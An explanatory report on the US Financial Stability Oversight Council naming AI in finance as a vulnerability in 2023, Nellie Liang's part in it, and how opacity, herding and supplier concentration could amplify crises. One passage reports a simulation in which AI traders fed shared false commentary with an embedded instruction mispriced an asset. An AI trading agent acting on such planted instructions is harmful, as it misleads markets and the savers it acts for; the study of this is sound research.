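# Nellie Liang and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council's Naming of AI as a Vulnerability

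## The Council, Liang's job and what "vulnerability" means

The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC) is a committee of US financial regulators that watches for dangers to the financial system as a whole. Congress created it in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, in response to the 2008 financial crisis, and the Treasury secretary chairs it. In December 2023 the Council's annual report listed the growing use of artificial intelligence (AI) in financial services as a vulnerability. This was the first time it had done so, as Sandra Lee noted in *Remarks by Deputy Assistant Secretary for the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2024). Lee was opening a two-day AI conference held in June 2024 by the Council and the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington.

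Nellie Liang was Treasury's under secretary for domestic finance throughout this period. The label's significance depends partly on the Council's ability to act on AI, which was limited, and partly on the technical sense in which financial regulators use the word "vulnerability". Liang had helped to set out that sense in a 2015 paper.

### What the Council can and cannot do

The Council has fifteen members, ten of whom vote, according to FSOC's *Annual Report 2023* (2023). The voting members are the Treasury secretary, the heads of eight federal agencies (among them the Federal Reserve, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation) and an insurance expert whom the president appoints. The other five members only advise. They are three state regulators and the directors of the Treasury's Federal Insurance Office and its Office of Financial Research, which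 collects data and does research for the Council.

Agency heads vote as they see fit, even when a bipartisan commission runs their agency. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2025), the Treasury secretary, as chair, calls the meetings and in practice sets the agenda, so the Council's priorities change with the secretary. Janet Yellen chaired the Council in 2023 and 2024.

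The same congressional researchers write that the Council "is not a regulator". It cannot tell a bank how to test an AI model or forbid a broker to use one. Such powers belong to the agencies whose heads sit on the Council.

The Council's work is mostly monitoring. Its members share data, commission analysis and report to Congress once a year. In the 2024 fiscal year it had only 36 full-time posts and $11 million, though the Office of Financial Research had another 162 posts and $119 million.

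Section 120 of the Dodd-Frank Act also lets the Council formally recommend, after asking the public for comments, that an agency tighten the rules on a financial activity. The agency may decline. In fifteen years the Council has used this procedure once, in 2012, for money market funds (funds that invest in very short-term debt and that many people treat like bank accounts), and the Securities and Exchange Commission then changed its rules. The Council also makes less formal recommendations in its annual report, mostly that agencies keep watching a problem or continue what they are already doing. The Congressional Research Service doubts that these have created much urgency.

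The Council's one hard power is designation. By a two-thirds vote that must include the chair's, it can place a large financial company that is not a bank under the supervision of the Federal Reserve. It has done so to four companies: the insurers AIG, Prudential and MetLife, and the lender GE Capital. MetLife won its release in court in 2016, and the Council had let the other three go by October 2018. The Federal Reserve never finished the special rules it had proposed for them, so none of the four ever had to follow those rules. (Eight payment and clearing systems, which the Council designated in 2012 under a separate part of the Act, remain on its list.)

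By the time the Council turned to AI, designation had been inactive for years. The federal inspectors general who audit the Council found that its designations committee did not meet between December 2019 and July 2024, although its charter called for quarterly meetings. The Council said it had no company to consider, according to CIGFO's *Audit of the Financial Stability Oversight Council's Designation of Nonbank Financial Companies* (2026).

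Designation applies to companies whose main business is finance, so it would seem not to cover a firm that sells AI models or cloud computing to banks, however many banks depend on that firm. The Council could still study AI, publish its findings and try to persuade others to act.

### Liang's place in this

Liang held none of the fifteen seats and had no vote on the annual report. She spent more than three decades at the Federal Reserve and was the first director of its Division of Financial Stability from 2010 to 2017, according to her Economic Strategy Group biography. She was under secretary from July 2021 to January 2025. From January 2023 to January 2025 she also chaired the committee on assessing vulnerabilities at the Financial Stability Board (FSB), the international body that monitors risks to the global financial system. She held both posts when the Council first named AI as a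 vulnerability. She is now a senior fellow at Brookings.

Liang's role in the Council's own work is harder to establish. The Council's permanent staff, the secretariat, sits inside the Treasury, and a deputy assistant secretary leads it. Lee held that post in 2023 and 2024, and the FSOC (2023) minutes of the 3 November meeting list Lee beside the Council's new framework for analysing risk. As under secretary for domestic finance, Liang ranked two levels above Lee, and her area plainly included financial stability. But the inspectors general do not mention the under secretary when they describe how the secretariat works, and Lee did not mention Liang in the conference speech. Liang's rank and area of responsibility put her close to the Council's work on AI but do not show that she directed it. Her own speeches are better evidence of her part.

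### Shocks and vulnerabilities

While she was at the Federal Reserve, Liang wrote *Financial Stability Monitoring* (2015), a survey article on how to watch a financial system for trouble, with two other economists, Daniel Covitz and Tobias Adrian. The article distinguishes shocks from vulnerabilities. A shock is an event that sets off losses, such as a fall in house prices or the failure of a large firm, and is difficult to prevent. A vulnerability is a feature of the system that amplifies shocks.

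A hypothetical example shows why the distinction is useful. Two investment funds each hold $100 of shares. The cautious fund bought them with $90 of its own money and $10 of borrowed money, while the indebted fund used $10 of its own and borrowed $90. Share prices then fall 8 percent, and each fund loses $8.

The cautious fund still has $82 of its own money and doesn't need to do anything. The indebted fund holds $92 of shares but has only $2 of its own money left. If its lenders allow it at most $10 of shares for each dollar of its own money, it can now hold only $20 of shares, so it has to sell $72 worth and use the money to repay debt.

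That is nine times what it lost. In general, a fund that starts at a limit of L dollars of assets for each dollar of its own must sell L − 1 dollars of assets for every dollar it loses. If many funds are in the same position, their sales push prices down again. A second fall of 5 percent would cost the indebted fund another $1, half of what it had left, and force it to sell more. It would also cost the cautious fund $4.60, though that fund borrowed very little. If the first fall had been 12 percent instead of 8, the indebted fund would have had $88 of shares against $90 of debt, and its lenders would have lost money too.

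The fall in share prices is the shock here, and the debt is the vulnerability. If the funds had little debt, the same 8 percent fall would cause losses but little further harm.

Regulators can do little about the fall, but they can limit how much funds borrow. If they set the limit at five to one, the indebted fund's $10 would support only $50 of shares. An 8 percent fall would then cost it $4 and force it to sell $16 of shares instead of $72. But the fund could also invest only half as much in good years. Covitz and colleagues make the general point that acting early against vulnerabilities lowers the risk to the system but makes it more expensive to move money from savers to borrowers.

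Debt, or leverage, is one of five main vulnerabilities in their article. The others are maturity transformation (paying for long-term assets with money that lenders can soon demand back), interconnectedness, complexity and the pricing of risk, which is how much extra return investors demand for holding risky assets. When investors demand very little, prices are high and can fall a long way.

Real crises run through longer chains than two funds and a lender. Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor who was teaching in Michigan during the Great Recession, traced one in her speech *A Policymaker's View of Financial Stability* (Cook, 2025). When the investment bank Lehman Brothers defaulted in September 2008, a money market fund could not repay its investors in full. Investors rushed to withdraw from such funds, and the funds stopped buying the riskier kinds of short-term debt. The big car-finance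 companies relied on selling that debt, so credit for car buyers dried up, sales plummeted, and unemployment in Michigan passed 14 percent in 2009. Lehman's default was the shock, and the dependence on short-term money carried it to people who had never dealt with Lehman.

### The Council's framework of November 2023

The Council used the same distinction when it wrote down its method. On 3 November 2023, six weeks before the Council approved the annual report that named AI as a vulnerability, its members voted unanimously for a new framework, according to the U.S. Treasury's *FSOC Approves Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risks* (2023). FSOC's *Analytic Framework for Financial Stability Risk Identification, Assessment, and Response* (2023) is a nonbinding public explanation of how the Council expects to work.

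In it the Council calls a financial system stable if it is resilient to "events or conditions that could impair its ability to support economic activity". The Council says it may respond to a risk by making a shock from inside the financial system less likely, by reducing vulnerabilities, or by making the system better able to absorb shocks. This scheme is the same as the 2015 article's, except that the Council is slightly more hopeful about preventing shocks. The Council then lists eight vulnerabilities that most often contribute to risk, four of which closely match items in the article.

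| Vulnerability in the 2023 framework | How it can make a shock worse | Closest match in the 2015 article |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage | Losses use up a borrower's own money and can force sales | Leverage |
| Liquidity risk and maturity mismatch | Short-term lenders leave and the borrower has to sell at bad prices | Maturity transformation |
| Interconnections | One firm's losses spread to its creditors and trading partners | Interconnectedness |
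| Operational risks | Essential systems or processes break down, for instance in a cyberattack | None |
| Complexity or opacity | Outsiders cannot readily see how a firm or market works | Complexity |
| Inadequate risk management | Firms lack good controls, or regulators lack the authority to demand them | None |
| Concentration | A few firms carry the exposures, or supply a service that others cannot quickly replace | None |
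| Destabilizing activities | A practice itself makes markets swing or encourages dangerous risk-taking | None |

The overlap does not show that the Council took its scheme from Liang's article. By 2023 the distinction was widely used in the field. The Federal Reserve, whose chair sits on the Council, bases its own monitoring on it, as Cook explained in a speech published in May (Federal Reserve, 2025). The Federal Reserve's *Purpose and Framework* cites Liang's 2015 article as a review of the research behind its approach. This documents a link between Liang's work and the Federal Reserve's approach, but not the Council's.

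The framework also covers how damage spreads. In the example of the two funds, the lenders' losses are what the Council calls exposures, and the forced sales are asset liquidation. Damage can also spread when a critical service fails and nobody else can provide it at a similar price and scale, or through contagion, when investors pull out of a healthy firm because it looks like one in trouble.

The Council received 37 comments on its draft, about half of them broadly favourable. Critics found the list's categories vague, and several called "destabilizing activities" circular. Others asked for numerical thresholds, so that the public could tell when a vulnerability had grown into a threat. The Council refused, saying that a threshold that works in one part of finance may be irrelevant in another. It offered sample measures instead, such as the ratio of debt to a firm's own capital. This is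 a reasonable answer, but it means the Council can name something as a vulnerability without first showing that it has passed a numerical threshold.

In March 2026 the Council, by then under Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, proposed in the Federal Register (2026) to replace the framework, as some of the critics had wanted. The new list would drop destabilizing activities, which the Council considered circular, and add asset valuations, which are similar to the pricing of risk in the 2015 article. The Council was still working on the final text in July, according to the U.S. Treasury's *READOUT* (2026) of that month's meeting.

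### What follows for the label

The eight vulnerabilities are general features such as debt and concentration, so AI is not one of them, but using AI might bring several of them. Dependence on a few suppliers would count as concentration, for example, and a model whose workings nobody can follow raises a problem related to opacity, although the framework is mostly concerned with opaque firms and markets. The Council used the word "vulnerability" more loosely in its annual report. The chapter on vulnerabilities and market developments covers subjects the Council is watching, including AI, commercial real estate, insurers and the market for US government debt.

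Naming something a vulnerability does not make it a "threat to financial stability", a phrase from the Dodd-Frank Act that matters for designation. In its 2023 framework, FSOC reserved that phrase for events or conditions that could "substantially impair" the financial system's ability to support the economy. The 2026 proposal would raise the threshold to severe damage to the wider economy.

Identifying a vulnerability also doesn't mean predicting a shock. The indebted fund might go for years without facing an 8 percent fall. Even when a shock looks likely, officials may expect the financial system to cope. In November 2025, Cook thought unusually large falls in asset prices had become more likely, but she did not see them as a risk to the financial system because it was resilient as a whole.

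A vulnerability can exist before it causes any harm, so the absence of damage is little evidence for or against one. Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank relied heavily on deposits too large for federal insurance to cover in full. This was a weakness even while depositors kept their money in the banks. In March 2023, according to FSOC, depositors withdrew more than 20 percent of their money in one day, and both banks had to close.

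## What the Council and Liang said about AI in 2023 and 2024

The 2023 report covered 14 vulnerabilities, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023) for 14 December, the day the members approved it. About two and a half pages were on AI. The Council named the use of AI in financial services as a vulnerability, not AI in general or the share prices of AI companies.

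### The AI section of the 2023 report

FSOC's *Annual Report* (2023) defined AI loosely, as machines doing things that people once thought required human intelligence. It acknowledged that even some kinds of regression, a decades-old statistical technique, might count. That definition could cover almost anything from a simple credit-scoring formula to a chatbot.

The Council began with AI's benefits, saying it can cut costs, find complicated relationships in data and make predictions more accurate. Financial firms were already using it to detect fraud, answer customers, review documents and decide who gets a consumer loan. Some used it extensively and others hardly at all.

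The Council then turned to the risks, starting with cyberattacks and model risk (the risk of loss from a model that is wrong or wrongly used). It gave the most space to opacity. If nobody can see how a model reached its answer, it is hard to judge the model's reasoning, and a wrong or biased result may go unnoticed. A lender might unknowingly break anti-discrimination laws. The Council noted that each technique for explaining models has weaknesses, and it held firms responsible for dealing with the problem.

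The Council was also concerned about data. People usually choose the variables in an ordinary statistical model, whereas the choice depends more on the data in an AI model. Some AI models also fit their training data so closely that they fail in new conditions. Suppose a bank trains a model on ten years of mortgages from a period when house prices were rising. Borrowers with no savings nearly always repaid in those years, because anyone in difficulty could sell the house at a profit, so the model gives savings little weight. Then prices fall, and these borrowers default. No one at the bank chose to ignore savings, and if the model is opaque, the bank may not have known that the model did so.

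The Council discussed generative AI, which produces text, images or software code, separately. It warned that generative AI can give false answers in prose so convincing that only an expert can spot the mistake, and that it can answer the same question differently on different days. A bank may also not know what data went into the model, in which case, the Council wrote, proper control of the data "may not be possible". Three paragraphs earlier, it had called such controls vital to the sound use of AI. Together, these statements imply that a bank using another company's generative model may be unable to do something the Council considered vital. The Council did not draw that conclusion or say what such a bank should do.

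The Council's recommendations on AI were mild. It recommended monitoring AI so that oversight would keep up with the risks, and it urged firms and regulators to build up their expertise. It also pointed to existing rules, writing in the body of the section that they "also apply to AI" but in the recommendations that they "may apply". It asked for no new law or rule on AI, though in the same report it asked Congress to give more agencies the power to examine banks' and other firms' outside suppliers, and to pass a law on stablecoins (digital tokens meant to hold a steady value).

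Nearly all the harms in the section fall on a single firm or its customers. The Council did not discuss herding, in which many firms act alike because they rely on similar models, or explain how one firm's bad model could hurt another firm. Its discussion of suppliers treated the industry's reliance on cloud computing companies as a possible risk to financial stability, and cited a survey in which 98 percent of financial organisations used some cloud computing, but did not extend the point to companies that sell AI models. The 2023 report shows that the regulators thought AI worth watching, but it is weak evidence that AI makes the financial system more fragile, because they left most of the argument for later.

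### What was new in December 2023

The Council's 2023 annual report identified AI as a vulnerability "for the first time", according to U.S. Treasury's *Financial Stability Oversight Council Releases 2023 Annual Report*. The Council had also discussed AI in its 2022 report, but not as a vulnerability, according to a footnote in U.S. Treasury's *Request for Information on Uses, Opportunities, and Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Insurance was also a new vulnerability in the 2023 report, as the law firm Davis Polk (2024) pointed out, but it attracted much less attention.

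The regulators were already familiar with AI. In 2021 five agencies whose heads vote on the Council, including the Federal Reserve, jointly asked the public about financial firms' use of AI. In November 2022 the Treasury examined AI in consumer lending. In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission proposed a rule on conflicts of interest when brokers and investment advisers use predictive software on their clients.

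AI was not a separate agenda item when the Council met to approve the report. The members spent the private part of the meeting on mortgage companies, hedge funds, climate risk and cybersecurity. In the public part, Yellen listed AI among the areas where the Council would keep working. She said its use could accelerate and existing risk management principles should apply to it. She also mentioned the executive order on AI that President Biden had signed on 30 October.

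### Liang's speech in Paris

Liang's fullest public treatment of the subject came five months later, in a speech at a Paris roundtable on AI in finance held by the FSB and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). The FSB (2024) dates the speech to 22 May 2024 and identifies Liang as both under secretary and chair of the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities, so Liang was speaking for an international body as well as for the Treasury.

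The law firm Orrick and XBRL International, which promotes a data standard for company accounts, each published a summary of the speech. Orrick's *FSB's Liang speaks on AI in finance* (2024) is more detailed but wrongly dates the speech to 4 June.

Liang began by saying that firms use AI to automate back-office work, run chatbots and inform trading strategies, and that it lets them analyse amounts and kinds of information that would otherwise be impractical to handle. She then named model risk as a main concern and said that careful design and good control of data could reduce it. XBRL International's *FSB highlights importance of data quality in AI for financial stability* (2024) focuses mainly on data quality, perhaps because of what the organisation promotes.

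Liang then turned from risks at single firms to risks to the financial system. She said AI might create new links among financial firms or strengthen old ones, which could threaten financial stability. The AI section of the 2023 report does not include this argument. Liang also raised concerns about privacy, surveillance and bias in automated decisions.

Liang pointed to three sets of existing rules that could address these risks. Model risk management covers how banks test and check their models, third-party risk management covers how they vet suppliers, and consumer protection law covers how they treat customers. In Orrick's account, regulators would still have to work out whether AI brought new risks that called for changes. XBRL International reports a firmer position, that Liang "advocated for the enhancement of existing frameworks". Orrick's account seems more likely, because Yellen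 took much the same position two weeks later.

Liang saw uses for AI in government as well, such as finding anomalies in data and catching fraud.

### What the roundtable heard

The meeting was private and held under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants repeat what they hear but not say who said it. Companies joined the officials in the morning, and a closed session followed in the afternoon. The organisers summarised the discussion four months later in the FSB's *OECD – FSB Roundtable on Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Finance* (2024).

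In May 2024, participants thought AI did not yet seem to be transforming finance. Banks mostly used generative AI internally, to summarise, translate and look things up, and people still supervised the automated work. Firms often tried an idea and dropped it because AI turned out to be the wrong tool. Participants expected the use of generative AI to grow.

Participants in the discussion complained that certain regulators define AI so broadly that it includes generalised linear models, a standard statistical tool, which adds to the cost of complying with the rules. The Council's definition is just as broad. That breadth did little harm in a report that imposed no duties, but it would matter a good deal in a rule.

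Participants also discussed the links Liang had raised. They agreed that dependence on the same suppliers could worsen existing weaknesses, but added that firms might use AI in different enough ways to reduce the effect. Authorities would therefore need to track both how varied the uses are and how few suppliers there are. At the time, they were struggling to collect data on either.

### The request for information

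On 6 June 2024 the Treasury asked the public to help fill this information gap by answering 19 questions, many with sub-questions, by 12 August. *Treasury and FSOC Sharpen Focus on Risks of AI in the Financial Sector*, by Hashmall, Sewell and colleagues at the law firm Freshfields, describes the questions. Part A covered which models firms use and what for, Part B covered benefits and risks and how firms manage them, and Part C covered what the Treasury should do next.

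The Treasury's list of possible risks was longer than the Council's six months earlier. It included herding, concentration and "monoculture", meaning that everyone depends on the same thing. The request covered every kind of financial company, from banks and insurers to money transmitters, and imposed no obligations on them.

The Treasury ran this project, not the Council. Its contacts were three officials who worked on policy for financial institutions, and Liang spoke for it. Markets Media's *US Treasury Requests Information on AI Use in Finance* (2024) reprinted the announcement, in which Liang said that talking to outsiders improved the Treasury's understanding of AI. Liang also said the Biden administration wanted innovation but also wanted to protect consumers, investors and the financial system.

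The statement reveals little about Liang's own views. It opens by describing the Treasury as "proud to be playing a key role in spurring responsible innovation", and Yellen used the whole sentence word for word in her speech the same day. Presumably both came from shared drafts, as official statements often do. Liang made a similar statement in December 2024, when the Treasury published its report on the replies.

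### The June 2024 conference

Yellen announced the request at the Council's conference with Brookings, which Lee told the audience was the first event of its kind the Council had hosted in almost a decade. The organisers wanted government and industry to discuss the risks AI might pose to the whole financial system, and how to limit them without stifling innovation, according to U.S. Treasury's *FSOC and the Brookings Institution to host Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The conference also let the Council act on its own advice about building expertise, as the hosts explained in Brookings Institution's *Strengthening our understanding of AI's potential risks and rewards* (2024).

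The conference was on the record, and anyone could watch online, but only invited guests could attend in person, according to the Benton Institute's *2024 Conference on Artificial Intelligence & Financial Stability* (2024). The first day, 6 June, was an afternoon at the Treasury. Yellen spoke, as did Michael Hsu, the acting head of the agency that supervises national banks. One panel then discussed the dangers to financial stability, another discussed how to adopt AI safely, and staff from three of the Council's member agencies gave the regulators' view.

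The next day the conference moved to Brookings, where the topics included the quality of data for AI models and the relationship between technology companies and finance. It ended with small-group discussions on markets, human oversight and regulation. Speakers over the two days came from universities, government, a fair-housing group and companies such as JPMorgan Chase, BlackRock and Amazon Web Services, according to the Brookings Institution's *AI and financial stability*.

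Yellen's keynote was her most extensive public statement on AI up to then, according to CNN's *Janet Yellen warns AI in finance poses 'significant risks'* (2024). In *Remarks by Secretary of the Treasury Janet L. Yellen*, Yellen (2024) applied the Council's November 2023 framework to AI, which the Council had not done in December. She named the complexity and opacity of models, firms' inadequate management of the risks, and the links that arise when many firms rely on the same data and models. She also said that a small number of vendors might supply the models, data and cloud computing. All of these correspond to items on the framework's list of eight vulnerabilities. Her speech therefore explains better than the 2023 report why AI might matter for the whole financial system, although she did not show how large the dangers were.

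Like Liang in Paris, Yellen said that regulators could build on existing guidance on models and suppliers. She promised a separate meeting on AI and insurance. She also suggested scenario analysis, in which officials or firms imagine a possible future in some detail and work out its consequences.

One scenario might be that half of all mortgage lenders use one company's model and a faulty update makes it reject most applicants. People would then ask how soon the lenders would notice, whether they could go back to their old methods and still employ anyone who knows them, and what a month with few new mortgages would do to house prices. Scenario analysis doesn't require anyone to estimate how likely the faulty update is. This makes it attractive for generative AI, which had too short a history in finance for anyone to calculate the odds of a disaster. The drawback is that people can only examine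 the scenarios they think of. Yellen said the method "could also be beneficial" but did not commit the Council to using it.

Yellen's keynote, Lee's opening remarks and the Brookings summary do not mention Liang, and neither does the U.S. Treasury's account of the first day, *FSOC and the Brookings Institution Host a Conference on Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Liang may well have been in the audience, but none of these accounts gives her a part in the programme.

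### Was Liang behind the naming of AI?

The records of how the Council produced its 2023 report do not support the conclusion that Liang put AI on the list of vulnerabilities. The reasons to suspect it are that Liang ranked above the official who ran the Council's office, had spent a career on financial stability and gave a keynote on AI within months of the report.

Liang attended the Council's meetings as a guest on 22 September, 3 November and 14 December 2023. This shows that she was well informed, but the guest lists were long. In November and December they included the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York and the head of the Federal Reserve division that Liang had once run.

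Paula Tkac, research director of the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta, briefed the members on the draft report at the November meeting and told them that the member agencies were writing it together, according to FSOC's *Minutes of the Financial Stability Oversight Council* (2023). The members then discussed which sectors and risks it might cover, though the minutes do not record whether AI came up. In December Tkac and Lee presented the finished report, and Lee called it the product of "substantial interagency engagement". The U.S. Treasury also credited the members, their agencies and their staffs.

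Minutes like these would not record an under secretary's private suggestion to the people writing the draft, so Liang may still have proposed the section. Her speech in Paris does not establish that she did, because she gave it five months after the vote, when AI was already on the Council's list, and at a meeting about AI.

The Council might well have named AI as a vulnerability even if someone other than Liang had been under secretary. Generative AI had caught the financial industry's attention during 2023, several of the Council's member agencies had been studying AI for years, and Biden signed the executive order six weeks before the vote.

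Liang probably knew about the AI section before the vote and probably agreed with it, given how close the Paris speech was to the Council's position. Showing that Liang wrote or proposed it would require other evidence, such as an early draft with Liang's comments or an account from someone who worked on it.

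## How AI could make a financial crisis worse

When a bank loses money on a bad AI model, the rest of the financial system suffers only if the losses spread or if many firms make the same mistake at once. The Council said little about either possibility in its 2023 report. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) went further in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, published in November 2024 while Liang chaired the FSB's committee on vulnerabilities. It singled out four dangers: dependence on a few suppliers, markets that move together, cyberattacks, and model risk from opaque models and poor data. The FSB also admitted that it lacked comprehensive data on how financial firms use AI. Much of the evidence therefore comes from experiments rather than real markets.

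### Opacity: errors that surface together

If a bank cannot see why its model gives the answers it does, it cannot tell in advance where the model will fail. It can check the model's past accuracy, but only under the conditions of the past few years. The mortgage model that ignored borrowers' savings would have passed such a check every year until house prices fell.

Many lenders can have this problem at once. Suppose twenty lenders trained their models on the same decade of rising house prices. The models may all have the same weak spot, even if different teams built them. When prices fall, the lenders all discover at about the same time that their loans are riskier than they thought. They all cut back on lending, fewer people can buy houses, and prices fall further. Opacity hides the models' errors until the change in the economy exposes them together. It would matter much less to the system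 if the models failed at random times.

There is some evidence that AI models do badly in unusual conditions. Paul Kedrosky, a venture capitalist and research fellow at MIT, tested language models on seven thinly disguised episodes from financial history, starting with the Great Depression. Kedrosky told a panel in May 2026 that the models underreacted to real crises and overreacted to trivial events, according to the Atlanta Fed's *How Will AI Transform Financial Markets?* (2026). He called the work experimental and gave no figures, so this evidence is only suggestive.

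A more detailed experiment shows how a model can pass a test and then behave differently in a market. In *Machine Spirits*, Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026) put six AI agents in a simulated market for 50 rounds and asked them to forecast an asset's price. The asset paid an average dividend of 3 per round and the interest rate was 5 percent, so it was worth 3 ÷ 0.05 = 60. The price in each round was the average forecast plus 3, divided by 1.05. The price was 60 if every agent forecast 60, and about 98 if every agent forecast 100, so a shared forecast well above the asset's value still turned out to be nearly correct.

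When all six agents ran on Google's Gemini-3-Flash, they forecast 60 throughout and the market was stable. The researchers then put one Gemini-3-Flash agent among five agents running on Qwen3-14B, a model that reliably produced price bubbles. The Gemini agent started by forecasting 60 but began to follow the trend after losing money. It earned more than the Qwen agents but made the market's swings worse. Testing Gemini-3-Flash only alongside copies of itself would not have revealed this problem.

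Liang and Yellen both answered the worry about opacity in 2024 with the usual reply, that existing guidance on model risk covers it. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued the main US guidance in 2011. They told banks to have independent people test each model and challenge its assumptions, and to keep comparing its predictions with what happened. They expected the same care with models that banks bought from others. A bank that couldn't explain a model could still limit its use or run a simpler one beside it.

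This reply is good for a single bank but weaker for the system, because each bank tests its own models and cannot see that nineteen others have the same weak spot. The 2011 guidance was also written for banks, not hedge funds. Because it was guidance rather than law, regulators could rewrite or withdraw it without going to Congress, so the strength of the reply depends on the guidance in force. Banks also need staff who can do the testing, and the Financial Stability Board found that they were scarce.

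Explaining models better would help, but it wouldn't be enough, because firms can all be wrong together about models they believe they understand. Hariom Tatsat, a director at Barclays who spoke on the same Atlanta Fed panel, has worked on finding the concepts inside language models that relate to credit risk and adjusting them. Tatsat described the tools as being at a very early stage and pointed out that before the last financial crisis, people thought they understood their models well and were wrong, at a cost of trillions of dollars.

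### Herding: ten funds and one signal

The danger is greater if firms also use the same models. Gary Gensler, who then chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was a voting member of the Council, argued in a December 2023 statement that if many firms rely on the same underlying model or data, they may receive the same signal and act on it together. Hilary Allen, a law professor at American University, also raised the risk of such herding at the June 2024 conference.

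This matters even if the shared model is no worse than the ones it replaces. In a hypothetical example, ten funds each have a 5 percent chance of getting a signal to sell on any given day. On average, 0.5 funds sell per day however the signals are related, but the relationship changes how often several funds sell on the same day. In the middle column below, each fund tosses a coin every day to decide whether to follow the shared signal or one of its own.

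| | Ten separate signals | Half shared, half separate | One shared signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of sellers | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance that nobody sells | 60% | 74% | 95% |
| Chance that five or more sell | about 1 in 16,000 | 3.4% | 5% |
| Chance that all ten sell | about 1 in 10 trillion | about 1 in 12,600 | 5% |

With one shared signal, all ten funds sell together on one day in twenty. The market is quieter on most days, so anyone judging by those days would think it safer. A single seller can usually find a buyer near the current price, but ten selling at once may have to accept much less. The lower price can then force funds with large debts to sell as well.

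The main objection to the concern about herding is that firms adapt their models differently. Thierry Foucault, a finance professor at HEC Paris, told the Atlanta Fed panel that one online marketplace offers more than 4,000 data sets, so even firms with the same algorithm may get different signals. Foucault had not researched herding directly, and he added that algorithms produce market data that other algorithms use, which could make herding more likely.

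This objection is only partly right, because modest differences between firms protect against the most extreme outcome much more than against one that is still bad. In the middle column, funds follow their own signals half the time. This makes it very unlikely that all ten will sell, but the chance that at least five will sell only drops from 5 percent to 3.4 percent.

#### How alike are AI models?

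Firms could in principle get more variety by buying from different AI companies. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested how much variety this provides in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one of their data sets, 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong answers. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even when they came from different companies. Random guessing is a weak baseline, however, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people would also tend to pick those.

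*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 yes-or-no forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Part of this comes from how the errors are measured. If three forecasters knew nothing and answered "50 percent" every time, their errors would have a correlation of exactly 1, because all three would make the same error on each question. The high correlations mean that switching to another company's model may not help much, but they don't prove that the models share some unusual flaw.

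#### Experiments with AI traders

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, studied trading directly. They separated each AI trader's behaviour into a response to mispricing, such as buying when an asset is cheap, and everything else. If N traders' "everything else" has variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, then the variance of the group's average is

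ρσ² + (1 − ρ)σ²/N.

Only the second part shrinks as more traders join. To measure the first part, the researchers gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and found that combining more models could not cut the variance below about half that of a single model. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, and whether the two came from the same company made no significant difference. These comparisons are early results because they rest on only 21 pairs drawn from the same seven models.

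They then simulated 100 rounds of trading in an asset whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. AI traders replaced some or all of the traders who bought and sold at random. Every AI trader in a given run used the same model, which was either one of two Anthropic models or a Google model. The more AI traders there were, the closer the price stayed to the true value. Acting alike helped because the traders were all responding to accurate information.

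That changed when the researchers gave every trader the same false commentary, which said that the information on the asset's value was 25 to 30 percent too high. In markets with only AI traders, the average gap between price and true value was five to seven times as large as in markets with only random traders. One of the Anthropic models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, traded in the right direction just 42 percent of the time.

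The test was severe because all eight pieces of commentary were in agreement in every round and included an instruction to act on the lower value. Real commentators disagree, and a real fund can check a claim against other sources. The simulation also had only one asset, and Ross and colleagues ran each setting just three times. Still, the results support the distinction that matters for Gensler's argument, which is that a shared model steadies the market when it is right and destabilises it when it is wrong.

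*Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025) reports a Federal Reserve experiment that repeated classic studies of herding with AI agents in place of people. The agents relied mostly on their own private information and copied others less than people did. Lisa Cook, who chairs the Federal Reserve Board's financial stability committee, said in her speech *The Opportunities and Risks AI Presents for the Economy and Financial System* (2026) that this could mean fewer bubbles. But in the same speech, she listed more correlated trading among the risks that policymakers and academics see in AI.

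The two are compatible. Hansen and Lee studied imitation, in which a trader ignores what it knows and follows the crowd. The ten funds in the example sell together because they have the same signal, not because they imitate one another, so they would still sell together if each trusted its signal more. Hansen and Lee also found that AI agents could be led to herd when herding was the best response to their situation.

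A market with a variety of models can be unstable too. Saxena and colleagues also ran their market 50 times with six different models, only two of which formed bubbles on their own. Bubbles formed in about half of the runs, sometimes after a long calm. The market with six identical Gemini agents had none. The number of models firms use would therefore be a poor measure of the danger, which also depends on how the models respond to each other.

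#### From trading to bank runs

None of these experiments shows that AI herding has already harmed a real market. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November 2026 that firms did not yet widely use generative AI to trade autonomously, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). Barr had already warned about herding in February 2025, as Treasury & Risk's *AI’s Speed Presents Risks to Financial Markets* (2025) reported. In the later speech, he added that AI agents managing people's money could move deposits automatically when they detect signs of trouble at a bank. Agents could act faster than Silicon Valley Bank's depositors did in 2023, and might respond to a rumour the customer had not heard.

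A slower run gives a bank time to sell assets or borrow, and gives regulators time to arrange a rescue. The agents can do harm even when their decisions are sound, since it makes sense to withdraw money from a bank when others are doing so. They might also prevent some runs by moving money gradually at the first signs of weakness, though the bank would still lose those deposits.

In the Federal Reserve's survey for its November 2026 report on financial stability, 87 percent of contacts named AI as a salient risk, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). Their concerns also included cyberattacks, complicated financing for AI companies and a fall in share prices, so the figure does not measure how many of them feared herding or how likely they thought it was.

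### Supplier concentration: outages and shared errors

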